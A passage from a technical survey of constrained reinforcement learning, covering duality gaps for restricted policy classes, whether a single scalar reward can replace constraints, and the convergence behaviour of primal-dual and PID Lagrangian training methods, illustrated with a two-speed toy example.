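Suppose the policy class in the two-speed example contains only "always fast" and "always slow". The first has a Lagrangian of 20 − 7λ and the second 10 + 3λ. The dual function is still the larger of the two, so its minimum is still 13. But the only feasible policy is now "always slow", which earns 10, so the gap is 3.

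The dual value is higher than any feasible policy in the class can earn because it is the return of a mixture outside the class, which uses "always fast" with probability 0.3 and "always slow" otherwise. A richer class has a smaller gap. If p can be any multiple of 0.04, the best feasible choice is 0.28, which earns 12.8, and the gap is 0.2. Letting the agent use a clock removes the gap, because the deterministic schedule described earlier earns 13, which equals the dual value.

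*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that deterministic policies have no duality gap, even without a clock, if the problem is non-atomic, which roughly means that no single state has positive probability. To see why, suppose that the state in the two-speed example also includes a number drawn afresh at each step, uniformly between 0 and 1. The rule "go fast if the number is below 0.3" is deterministic and earns 13. In the original example, one state has all the probability, so the result does not apply.

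Paternain and colleagues measure the richness of a class by how closely it can imitate an arbitrary policy. A parameterisation is ε-universal if for every policy π there is a θ such that, in every state s,

Σ_a |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. Small errors of this kind can compound, because a wrong action also leads to wrong states later. If x is the total difference between the occupancies of π and π_θ, each step adds a new error of at most ε and carries over the earlier difference, discounted by γ. Thus x ≤ ε + γx, and so x ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

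This leads to a bound on the dual value:

P* ≥ D*_θ ≥ P* − (B_0 + B Σ_i λ_i) ε/(1 − γ)².

Here B_0 is the largest size of the per-step reward, B is the largest size of any per-step utility, and the λ_i are the optimal prices after the thresholds are tightened slightly. Paternain and colleagues state the bound with only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). That is correct for returns expressed as per-step averages, but discounted totals require a second factor, which their proof omits.

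For example, an agent might start in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, where it can either stay or move to a state that gives −1 per step for ever. Every policy in the class moves with a probability of at least 1%, so ε is 0.02. At γ = 0.9, always staying returns 10, while the best policy in the class returns 8.35. The loss of 1.65 is far more than the 0.2 that a single factor allows, but within the 2 that two factors allow. At γ = 0.99, the same ε would allow a loss of up to 200, the whole range of possible returns, so the class must be very accurate when the horizon is long.

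The theorem also compares the restricted dual value, D*_θ, with the best return of all policies, P*, rather than directly with the best return in the class, P*_θ. If the class contains only "always fast" and "always slow", D*_θ equals P*, although the best feasible policy in the class earns 3 less.

A similar argument does bound the gap of the class itself. We tighten every threshold by Bε/(1 − γ)², take the best policy for the tightened problem, and imitate it within the class. The imitation error is no larger than the tightening, so the resulting policy is feasible for the original thresholds. Its return falls short of P* by at most the same amount as in the bound above, provided that the tightened problem still satisfies Slater's condition. This condition fails for the class with two policies. Its ε is 1, because p = 0.5 is far from both members, and the cost limit of 3 is too small to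 tighten by the required 100.

*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, has a theorem of this second kind. The duality gap depends mainly on how well the model's parameters cover the space of policies, and is zero if the coverage is perfect.

Paternain and colleagues tested how the policy class affects the duality gap in a grid world where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when the policy had a separate table entry for every state and an exact search found the best policy at each price. They then made the policy class coarser by forcing neighbouring states to share action probabilities. The gap grew, and under the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

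### From the right price to a usable policy

The dual function can be hard to compute even when the duality gap is zero. For given prices, L is still non-convex in θ, so a learning algorithm may stop at a local maximum. Paternain and colleagues assume that the result always lies within some δ of the true maximum, and their guarantee for the final value includes this δ. The assumption is reasonable where reinforcement learning works well, but the theorem does not show that it holds in a new problem. If the search stops too early, the computed value can lie below P* and would then not be an upper bound.

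Real networks may also be far from universal. Paternain and colleagues point out that the network often outputs only the mean of a probability distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve over steering angles and the car has an obstacle straight ahead. The network cannot represent a policy of swerving left half the time and right half the time, because a bell curve centred between the two would often steer the car into the obstacle. Adding more neurons does not help, because the output is still a single bell curve.

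An agent that knows the exact price still needs a policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal price. If only one policy maximises it, that policy is the solution. But several policies can tie. At λ = 1 in the two-speed example, every policy has a Lagrangian of 13, including "always fast", which breaks the limit.

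One way to break such ties is to add a small bonus for randomness. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add τ times the entropy of the action probabilities to the reward at each step, which makes the best policy at each price unique. In the two-speed example that policy is

p = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, a price of about 1.085 gives exactly p = 0.3, so the right price now identifies the right policy.

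With a smaller τ, the bonus distorts the problem less, but the policy is more sensitive to errors in the price. Lu and colleagues prove that if the dual value at the chosen price is within Δ of its minimum, the policy misses each threshold by at most an amount proportional to √(Δ/τ). Its loss of reward has a similar bound, plus a term proportional to τ for the distortion from the bonus. In the two-speed example, setting the price 0.01 too low raises the cost from 3 to about 3.2 at τ = 0.1, but to about 5.4 at τ = 0.01.

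Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which has a similar effect. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that, with this penalty, the dual function has an explicit formula and curves upwards around its minimum. A developer can find the optimal prices, then train the model once at those prices, without constraints. The result applies to a model that can represent any distribution over answers. For models with a limited set of parameters, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves only that its algorithm's final policy comes within some distance of the optimum.

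A richer class can narrow the gap and also bring the recovered solution closer to feasibility. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) proves this for supervised learning. If every function in the full space lies within ν of a function the model can express, the constraint values at the optimal price differ from those of the ideal solution by at most an amount proportional to √ν. The bound is looser when the constraints are more demanding, because their prices are then higher.

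They tested this by training a small network to predict whether offenders would reoffend, while requiring its predictions to change little if the recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the network still violated at least one constraint in 85% of the training iterations shown, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration does not guarantee a feasible network. However, the final network did about as well, on both accuracy and the constraints, as a predictor that picked a network at random from the training run for each prediction. Increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

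The proof does not carry over directly to CMDPs. It requires a strictly curved objective, so that the ideal solution at each price is unique, but an expected return is linear in the occupancies. Adding an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from a reference model gives the objective some curvature.

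## Whether a single reward could do the same work

Since the right prices give the best return under the constraints, a designer might hope to do without constraints altogether. The argument has three steps:

1. A CMDP has no duality gap.
2. At the optimal prices, the highest weighted return therefore equals the best return under the constraints.
3. An agent that maximises this single weighted reward therefore solves the constrained problem.

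The first two steps of this argument are sound whenever Slater's condition holds. The third is wrong, because a policy can reach the highest weighted return without meeting the constraints. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore return a policy that violates the constraints, even when they have been used to find good weights.

### Many policies tie at the right price

In the two-speed example, suppose the agent loses w units of reward for each unit of cost. Going fast is then worth 2 − w per step, and going slow is worth 1. At w = 0.9 the agent always goes fast and incurs a cost of 10, more than three times the limit. At w = 1.1 it always goes slow, which incurs no cost but gives up 3 units of return that the limit would have allowed. At w = 1, the optimal Lagrange multiplier, every probability p of going fast gives the same weighted return. The weighted reward therefore does not favour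 p = 0.3, the best choice within the limit, over p = 0 or over p = 1, which exceeds the limit.

A different reward would not help. Any reward that depends only on the state and action gives a fixed amount for "fast" and a fixed amount for "slow". If one amount is larger, the agent always picks that speed, and if they are equal, all policies have the same expected return.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that maximising a weighted reward is enough to solve a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy", and refutes it in general. An MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if the belief were true, that policy would also solve the constrained problem. But in some CMDPs, every deterministic stationary policy is worse than the best randomised one.

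The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent with nothing to gain by changing strategy. In the two-speed example, the opponent sets the penalty, and changing it makes no difference only when p = 0.3.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example closer to a real task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, R_1 and R_2, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base, R_0. From the base it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. Suppose instead that a single reward gives the agent 1 per step at the base, λ_1 in the first region and λ_2 in the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time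 at the base, so at least one region gets a quarter or less. If either weight is above 1, the agent settles in one region for ever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, whether or not it meets the two requirements.

The third step does hold when only one policy maximises the weighted reward. In the two-speed example, this happens when the limit is above 10 and the penalty weight is zero, or when the limit is exactly 0 and the weight is above 1. If the states and actions are finite and some policy can avoid a cost entirely, a large enough penalty enforces a total ban on that cost. A single reward is therefore adequate for many simple prohibitions, but difficulty arises with limits that allow some cost.

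### What the reward hypothesis requires

The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer, is a well-known general form of the idea that one reward is enough. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Proving or refuting the hypothesis requires first defining what counts as a goal, and the formal results differ mainly in how they define it.

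In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. They prove that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express. In one example, an agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are those that use a different action in each state. If both of these policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, so the unacceptable policies, which use the same action in both states, are optimal too.

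The theorem covers only deterministic policies, and Abel and colleagues leave constrained problems to future work. The theorem therefore does not show that constraints express more than rewards do. Still, constraints can express a version of this example. Suppose the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does, and require it to use the first action on exactly half of all steps in the long run. This requirement can be written as two inequalities, and the only deterministic stationary policies that satisfy them are the two acceptable ones.

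*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reports a general result by Miura (2022) that constraints can draw strictly more distinctions between a set of good policies and a set of bad ones than a single Markov reward can.

Skalse and Abate treat a goal as a ranking of all policies. They argue that a learning algorithm in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several returns only if a weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking. They apply this result to a constrained ranking that puts every feasible policy above every infeasible one, orders feasible policies by reward, and orders infeasible ones by how close they come to the threshold. No single Markov reward reproduces this ranking except in trivial cases, such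 as when every policy is feasible.

No single reward can produce the constrained ranking in the two-speed example. That ranking starts with p = 0.3, continues down to p = 0, and then lists the policies above 0.3. The return from any single reward is linear in p, so as p increases, the return can only rise throughout, fall throughout, or stay constant.

This result bears directly on constraints, but it sets a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate note that if the goal is just one deterministic stationary policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal, such as a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But the designer has to know that policy before writing the reward.

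Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** any two distributions are comparable.
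- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go round in circles.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, this stays true after mixing both with the same C in the same proportion.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same first step before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by that step's discount factor.

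Constrained goals can violate independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent acts twice, going left (L) or right (R) each time, and its expected utility must be at least 0. The histories LL and RL both give a reward of 1 and a utility of −1, while RR gives a reward of 0 and a utility of 1. An even mixture of RL and RR has an expected utility of 0, so it is feasible and ranks above LL, which is not. Mixing each option half and half with RR reverses this ranking. The first option's expected reward falls to 0.25, while the second becomes feasible, with an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected utility of 0.

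Their example against continuity contains a mistake, because RR, the outcome they treat as infeasible, satisfies the constraint. The two-speed example does violate continuity. The policy p = 0.3 is better than "always slow", which is better than "always fast". But p = 0.3 uses up the whole limit, so mixing in any amount of "always fast" makes it infeasible, and no mixture of the two is exactly as good as "always slow".

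The first four axioms alone guarantee that a reward exists, though it may depend on the whole history. Constrained goals can violate two of these axioms, so even a reward that depends on the whole history may be unable to reproduce a constrained ranking.

This could count against the reward hypothesis or against constrained goals. Bowling and colleagues conclude that CMDPs do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the example of an animal that gathers food within a limited budget for risk. The paper accepts that a single reward can combine several drives, even if their weights depend on the situation, but argues that it cannot capture a drive that acts as a limit. The reversal is reasonable when the runs share a budget, because the surplus from RR offsets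 the deficit from LL. It is harder to defend when each run affects a different person, who gains nothing from a surplus in someone else's run.

### Breaking ties and adding memory

A designer who needs only a good policy, and not a correct ranking of all policies, can, for example, add the entropy bonus described earlier, which leaves a single best policy at each price. In the two-speed example, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 changes the cost from 10 to about 7.3 at a price of 0.9, and from 0 to about 2.7 at a price of 1.1. This resolves the problem of ties, but the designer still has to find the right price. The bonus also depends on the policy's action probabilities, so it is not a reward for states and actions in the usual sense.

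Another option is to give the policy more information. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state and multipliers, and the agent learns a policy π(a | s, λ) that maximises the weighted reward at each λ. During use, the agent follows this policy for a fixed number of steps, T_0, and then updates each multiplier:

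λ_i ← max(0, λ_i − η × (average of g_i over those steps − c_i)),

where c_i is the required average per step and η is the step size. If the agent falls short of a requirement, its price rises. If the agent exceeds the requirement, the price falls. The multiplier thus acts as a memory of past shortfalls.

Suppose the two-speed agent is allowed an average cost of at most 0.3 per step, with η = 0.1 and an update after every step. When λ is below 1, the agent goes fast and λ rises by 0.07. When λ is above 1, the agent goes slow and λ falls by 0.03. The agent therefore ends up going fast on about three steps in every ten. At almost every step its policy is either "always fast" or "always slow". The agent solves the problem by switching between these policies, though neither solves it alone.

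If some policy satisfies every requirement by some margin, the scores are bounded, and the averages between updates are unbiased estimates of the policy's long-run averages, then the long-term averages in each run of the method satisfy every requirement with probability one. Under the same conditions, the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds the difference between a single step's score and its required average. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square field. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

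The guarantee covers long-run averages but not discounted totals. If λ starts at 0, the two-speed agent goes fast on its first 15 steps. At γ = 0.9, these steps alone have a discounted cost of about 7.9, over the limit of 3. The agent is also not quite maximising a single return, because it learns the best policy for each λ as if λ were fixed.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, go further and use one fixed reward on an enlarged state. The extra state variable z starts at 0, rises when the agent misses the constraint and falls when it has a surplus. On each step the agent receives

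r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the next value of z. The function Φ is zero for negative z, grows quadratically up to a width W, and then grows in a straight line with slope Λ. When we add up the rewards over a run, the intermediate values of Φ cancel. The total is the ordinary reward minus Φ at the final value of z, so only the final shortfall matters.

In the two-speed example, let z rise by 0.7 on each fast step and fall by 0.3 on each slow one, and let Φ(z) = z²/10 for z between 0 and 10. Over 1,000 steps without discounting, going fast n times gives a total of 1,000 + n − (n − 300)²/10 for n between 300 and 310. This is highest at n = 305, only 5 over the agent's allowance of 300. Many policies still tie because the fast steps can come in any order, but this is harmless since they all have the same total cost.

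Yu and colleagues prove that, over T steps, both the total violation and the shortfall in reward grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. The average of each per step therefore tends to zero. The best earlier rate for an efficient algorithm in this setting was T^(2/3). They attribute the improvement to keeping the reward fixed, because changing a multiplier changes the reward and therefore all the values the agent has estimated. The proof assumes finitely many states and a known margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint. This result is the best evidence so far that a single reward can replace a constraint, though the designer has to build the constraint into the state.

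Vamplew and colleagues consider a cruder method, which gives the whole reward at the end of a run, after checking whether the accumulated total has reached its threshold. Learning is slow because the agent gets no feedback until the end, and the state again has to include the accumulated totals. The check also applies to each run separately. A policy that goes fast forever in 30% of runs, and slow in the rest, meets an average limit of 3 but would fail the check in the fast runs.

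### Choosing weights and choosing thresholds

Most designers who use a single reward pick a fixed penalty and see how it works. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested this approach with penalties of 1, 5 and 50. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay within a safe region narrower than the circle. Robots trained with a penalty of 1 maximised reward but incurred very high costs, while those trained with a penalty of 5 kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. The constrained algorithm, which recalculates the penalty at every update, kept the cost close to its limit while still earning reward.

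The pattern resembles the two-speed example, where a small change in the weight flips the policy from one extreme to the other. However, only three penalties were tested, so one between 1 and 5 might still work well. The robots may also have failed at 5 for a different reason, because a penalty that suits a policy that already runs well can keep one early in training from moving at all.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava and saving battery, with lava penalties ranging from 0 to 1. When the researchers added the weighted penalties to the reward, the smallest non-zero lava penalty, 0.01, was enough to reduce visits to the lava almost to the minimum. This is probably because the training method rescales rewards within each group of runs, so a tiny penalty can have a large effect when the runs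 differ in little else. The agent reached the goal more often when the researchers combined advantages, which measure how much better a run does than its group, instead of raw rewards. The effect of a weight can therefore depend on details of the training method that are unrelated to the designer's goal.

The right weights also depend on the environment. Suppose going fast in the two-speed example starts to earn 3 per step instead of 2. The optimal weight rises from 1 to 2, and an agent with the old weight of 1.1 switches from never going fast to always going fast, at a cost of 10. A limit of 3 still means the same thing, and the best stationary policy is still p = 0.3. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the right weights depend on transition probabilities that the designer usually does not know. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several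 environments without having one that works in all of them.

Vamplew and colleagues report the same difficulty in their work on avoiding side effects. On some problems, they took much longer to tune an agent with a single reward to behave safely than to tune one with separate objectives. They add that an agent trained on a single combined reward has to learn a new policy whenever people's priorities change.

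Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that solving the general problem also solves its special cases. A single reward is easier to train on, and Vamplew and colleagues concede that methods with several objectives usually need more computation and have less mature software. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that better single-reward methods also help with constrained problems, because many constrained algorithms train on a weighted reward and adjust the weights as they go.

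A weight is also the natural choice when the designer already knows the rate of exchange between cost and reward. Suppose each unit of cost in the two-speed example is wear that takes 0.5 units of reward to repair. The designer should then subtract 0.5 from the reward per unit of cost, and the agent should always go fast, for a net return of 20 − 5 = 15. A cost limit of 3 would reduce the net return to 13 − 1.5 = 11.5 without adding any protection, because the subtracted repairs already account for the wear.

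## Learning the policy and the prices together

A designer who knows the limit but not the right price can let an algorithm learn the price during training. One way is to find the best policy at some price, measure its cost, adjust the price and repeat, but this needs a full training run for every price. A primal-dual algorithm instead repeatedly makes one small change to the policy and one to the price. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe it as perhaps the most commonly used algorithm in constrained reinforcement learning. Its main weakness is that the policy and the price can circle the solution without settling on it.

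### The two updates

With one cost and a limit d, the Lagrangian is L(θ, λ) = J_0(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d). The policy update changes θ to increase L, and the price update changes λ to decrease it.

The uphill direction for θ comes from the probability of a run, which is the product

μ(s_0) π_θ(a_0 | s_0) P(s_1 | s_0, a_0) π_θ(a_1 | s_1) P(s_2 | s_1, a_1) …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on θ. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

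∇_θ L = E[ G_λ Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where G_λ is the run's discounted total of r − λC. The transition probabilities P have dropped out, which is why the agent can estimate this gradient from runs without knowing them.

Single runs make this estimate very noisy. Most algorithms therefore replace G_λ with the advantage A_λ(s, a), which is how much more penalised return the agent expects after action a in state s than after an action drawn from its policy. Ding and colleagues write the gradient as

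∇_θ L = (1/(1 − γ)) E[ A_λ(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) ],

with state-action pairs drawn from the occupancy measure. In the two-speed example this comes to 10(1 − λ)p(1 − p), so the agent speeds up when the price is below 1 and slows down when it is above 1.

The slope of L in λ is d − J_C, and moving downhill gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The full algorithm repeats five steps:

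1. **Collect runs.** The agent follows the current policy for a batch of runs and records states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. **Estimate the cost return.** The average discounted cost over the batch estimates J_C. At p = 0.3 in the two-speed example, 100 runs give a standard error of about 0.1.
3. **Estimate the advantages.** The algorithm fits a critic, a function that predicts future totals from the current state, and compares its predictions with what happened.
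4. **Update the policy.** It averages A_λ ∇_θ log π_θ over the batch and moves θ a small step in that direction.
5. **Update the price.** It applies the formula for λ, using the estimate of J_C from step 2.

With several constraints, each has its own J_C, λ and limit. Implementations differ mostly in step 3. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) fits a single critic to r − λC. Stooke and colleagues fit separate critics to reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. They also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise produce very large steps.

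### Why the plain algorithm circles

Treat p itself as the parameter of the two-speed policy and let the steps become very small. The two updates then become

p′ = 10(1 − λ) and λ′ = 10p − 3,

where the prime means the rate of change during training. Both rates are zero only at the solution, p = 0.3 and λ = 1. Elsewhere the squared distance to the solution, (p − 0.3)² + (λ − 1)², changes at the rate

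20(p − 0.3)(1 − λ) + 20(λ − 1)(p − 0.3) = 0.

The distance never changes, so the pair (p, λ) moves in a circle.

Suppose training starts with p = 0.5 and a price of zero. The agent speeds up until it always goes fast, and the price climbs. When the price reaches 1, the cost is still 10, so the price keeps climbing until the cost falls to 3. By then the price is about 1.7, and the agent slows until it always goes slow before the price has come back down. Because p must stay between 0 and 1, this limit trims the largest loops. The motion ends on the circle that just touches p = 0, where p swings between 0 and 0.6. The cost swings between 0 and 6, so its peak is twice the limit.

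The plain algorithm does slightly worse with finite steps. At a step size of 0.01, each pair of updates increases the distance to the solution by about 0.5% until p reaches the edge of its range. Using θ instead of p changes the shape of the loops, but they still close.

Stooke and colleagues explain the circling using control engineering. The price is set by a running total of past violations, a method engineers call integral control. A running total peaks only when the violation has fallen to zero, so the price lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They observed this lag in a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, whose cost oscillated throughout training.

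### Damping the motion

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives p″ = −100(p − 0.3), the equation of a frictionless spring. In general, friction comes from the curvature of the reward and cost returns, as Stooke and colleagues recount from Platt and Barr (1988). The two-speed example has no friction because both returns are linear in p.

One remedy is to add curvature. The augmented Lagrangian method subtracts a quadratic penalty, (c/2)(J_C − d)², from the Lagrangian. The solution stays where it was, because the penalty is zero there, but the policy's equation becomes p′ = 10(1 − λ) − 10c(10p − 3), and hence

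p″ = −100(p − 0.3) − 100c p′.

The last term is friction. At c = 0.05 the swings shrink by about 80% per cycle, and from c = 0.2 upwards p approaches 0.3 without oscillating. (These equations penalise costs below the limit as well as above it, which does no harm here because the constraint binds.)

Stooke and colleagues change the price instead. Their PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, sets

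λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C^prev)),

where I is the running total of violations, kept at zero or above, and J_C^prev is the cost at the previous update. With K_P = K_D = 0 this is the ordinary method. The proportional term raises the price as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes the surcharge as soon as the cost is back under it.

In the two-speed example, the proportional term gives the same friction as the quadratic penalty, with K_P in place of c. This holds more generally for small steps. The gradient of the penalty is c(J_C − d) times the gradient of the cost, so it moves θ just as adding c(J_C − d) to the price would. Stooke and colleagues find an extra, possibly harmful term in the penalty method's friction, but their λ already contains the same term. Their version has the practical advantage of changing only the price rule.

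The derivative term raises the price while the cost is still rising towards the limit. In the two-speed example, if λ includes only the integral and derivative terms, the agent speeds up more slowly, but p still swings just as far. In the robot experiments, however, the derivative term removed overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. A likely reason for the difference is that a neural network responds to a new price with a delay, which the example leaves out.

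In the same experiments, proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of K_I while returns stayed high. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but at high values the price jumped between extremes and the robot's return was lower. The controller's settings also have to grow with the scale of the reward, because multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the right price by 10. Stooke and colleagues avoided this retuning by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. The learning curves were then nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

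### Which variable should move slowly

Another approach is to update one variable much more slowly than the other, so that the fast one can settle before the slow one changes much. Researchers disagree about which should be slow.

Tessler and colleagues update the price more slowly than the policy. Both step sizes shrink during training, and the ratio of the price's step to the policy's step tends to zero. They prove that the algorithm then converges with probability one to a feasible policy, if returns are bounded and every local minimum of the cost is feasible. They do not prove that this policy is the best feasible one. A variant of the theorem covers limits on quantities such as average torque, where the critic trains on a discounted cost but the price updates use the true constraint. This variant requires the local minima of the discounted cost to satisfy the true constraint.

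In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that changing the prices more slowly than the policy "just cannot work" and that the policy should be the slow variable. The solution to the constrained problem is the best policy against an opponent who sets prices in response to it, so the prices should have time to respond to each policy. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions. At update k, the step size was 1/k for the slow variable and 1/√k for the fast one. Only the slow variable converged, so when the prices were slow, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes.

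The two-speed example supports this objection. Its only local minimum of cost is "always slow", which is feasible, so the example meets Tessler and colleagues' conditions. When the price is updated slowly, λ converges to 1, but p keeps swinging between 0 and about 0.6. The proof assumes that the policy settles on some θ(λ) at each fixed price, and then analyses the price updates as if the policy were always θ(λ). In the example, θ(λ) jumps from "always fast" to "always slow" at λ = 1.

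Slow prices work if the best policy at each price is unique and changes smoothly with the price. With the entropy bonus described earlier, at a weight of 0.1, a slow price rises when it is below 1.085 and falls when it is above, so the price and the policy both converge. Without such a bonus, if the best policy within the limits has to randomise and the policy class can express every policy, several policies tie at the right price, and we should expect a jump there. A more restricted network may have a single best policy at each price, which could be why slow prices often work in practice. On six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%, Tessler and colleagues' final policies used between 15.2% and 26.7%, and three were slightly over the limit.

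Szepesvári's order has problems too. The post's simulation converged slowly, with oscillations, and Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of the method. In the two-speed example with the same step sizes, p still swings between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 after 10,000 updates. Stooke and colleagues also note that when prices change slowly, the agent may go through many infeasible policies before the penalty takes full effect.

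### Guarantees for the average policy

Convergence "in the limit" is little help to someone with a fixed training budget. Ding and colleagues prove a rate for a method that uses the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than the parameters. For a policy with a separate softmax entry for every state and action, the update is simple:

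π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( α A_λ(s, a)/(1 − γ) ),

where α is the policy's step size. In the two-speed example, each update multiplies the odds of going fast, p/(1 − p), by e^(10α(1 − λ)).

The theorem assumes exact gradients and a policy that beats the threshold by some margin ξ. Rewards and utilities lie between 0 and 1. After T updates, the shortfall in reward, averaged over all the policies so far, is at most

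7 / ((1 − γ)²√T),

and the average violation is at most (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)²√T). Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. They are loose, though. At γ = 0.9 the first guarantees an average shortfall below 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, only after 490,000 updates.

This result holds even though the returns are not concave in θ. For any two policies π and π′, the return of π minus that of π′ equals the average advantage under π′ of the actions that π takes, weighted by π's occupancies and divided by 1 − γ. The proof uses this identity to show that steadily shifting probability towards actions with high advantages closes the gap to the best policy.

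Ding and colleagues' best bound for the ordinary policy gradient on a table of probabilities shrinks only as T^(−1/4). The bound grows with the numbers of states and actions, and it requires an initial policy that earns at least as much as the constrained optimum. When the natural-gradient method has to estimate everything from samples, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs to reach an accuracy of ε. Restricted policy classes leave an error that further training does not remove.

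All these bounds concern averages, which circling does not affect. In the two-speed example, p averages exactly 0.3 over one full circle. To use the guarantee, a developer has to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each deployment. Lu and colleagues object that storing the policies takes a lot of memory, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice, so the deployed policy may violate it badly.

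### Guarantees for the last policy

Most developers deploy the last policy from training, so more recent work tries to make that policy converge. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives two methods in which the policy and the price move at the same speed.

The first is regularisation, which adds τ times the policy's entropy to the Lagrangian, along with τλ²/2, which pulls the price towards zero. Both terms damp the motion but introduce a small bias. In the two-speed example with τ = 0.1, the motion settles at p ≈ 0.311 and a cost of about 3.11, slightly over the limit. Ding, Wei and colleagues show that training against a slightly stricter limit can remove the remaining violation.

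The second is an optimistic method. It takes a trial step using the previous gradient, measures the gradient at the trial point, and then takes the real step from where it started. Looking ahead corrects for the lag. At a step size of 0.01 in the two-speed example, each update brings the pair (p, λ) about 0.5% closer to the solution, while the plain method moves it 0.5% further away.

In a small experiment with the same step size for every method, the plain natural-gradient method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint. The optimistic method reached the highest reward, and the regularised one came close. PID control hardly oscillated but reached a much lower reward, although different settings might have improved its result.

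Two papers from 2026 extend these results. Lu and colleagues allow several constraints and drop the common assumption that runs can start in every state. If the algorithm nearly solves the regularised problem at each price, it needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations. With one policy update per price update, it needs about 1/ε^3.5, provided the first policy is already close to the best one at the initial price. With K policy updates per price update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K, so two updates lower it to 2.75.

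Those results assume exact gradients. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is about an agent that has to explore an unknown environment. It improves on an analysis in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) and covers large state spaces if a suitable set of features describes them well enough.

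| Method | Setting | Effort for accuracy ε, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised (Ding, Wei and colleagues) | Exact gradients | 1/ε⁶ updates |
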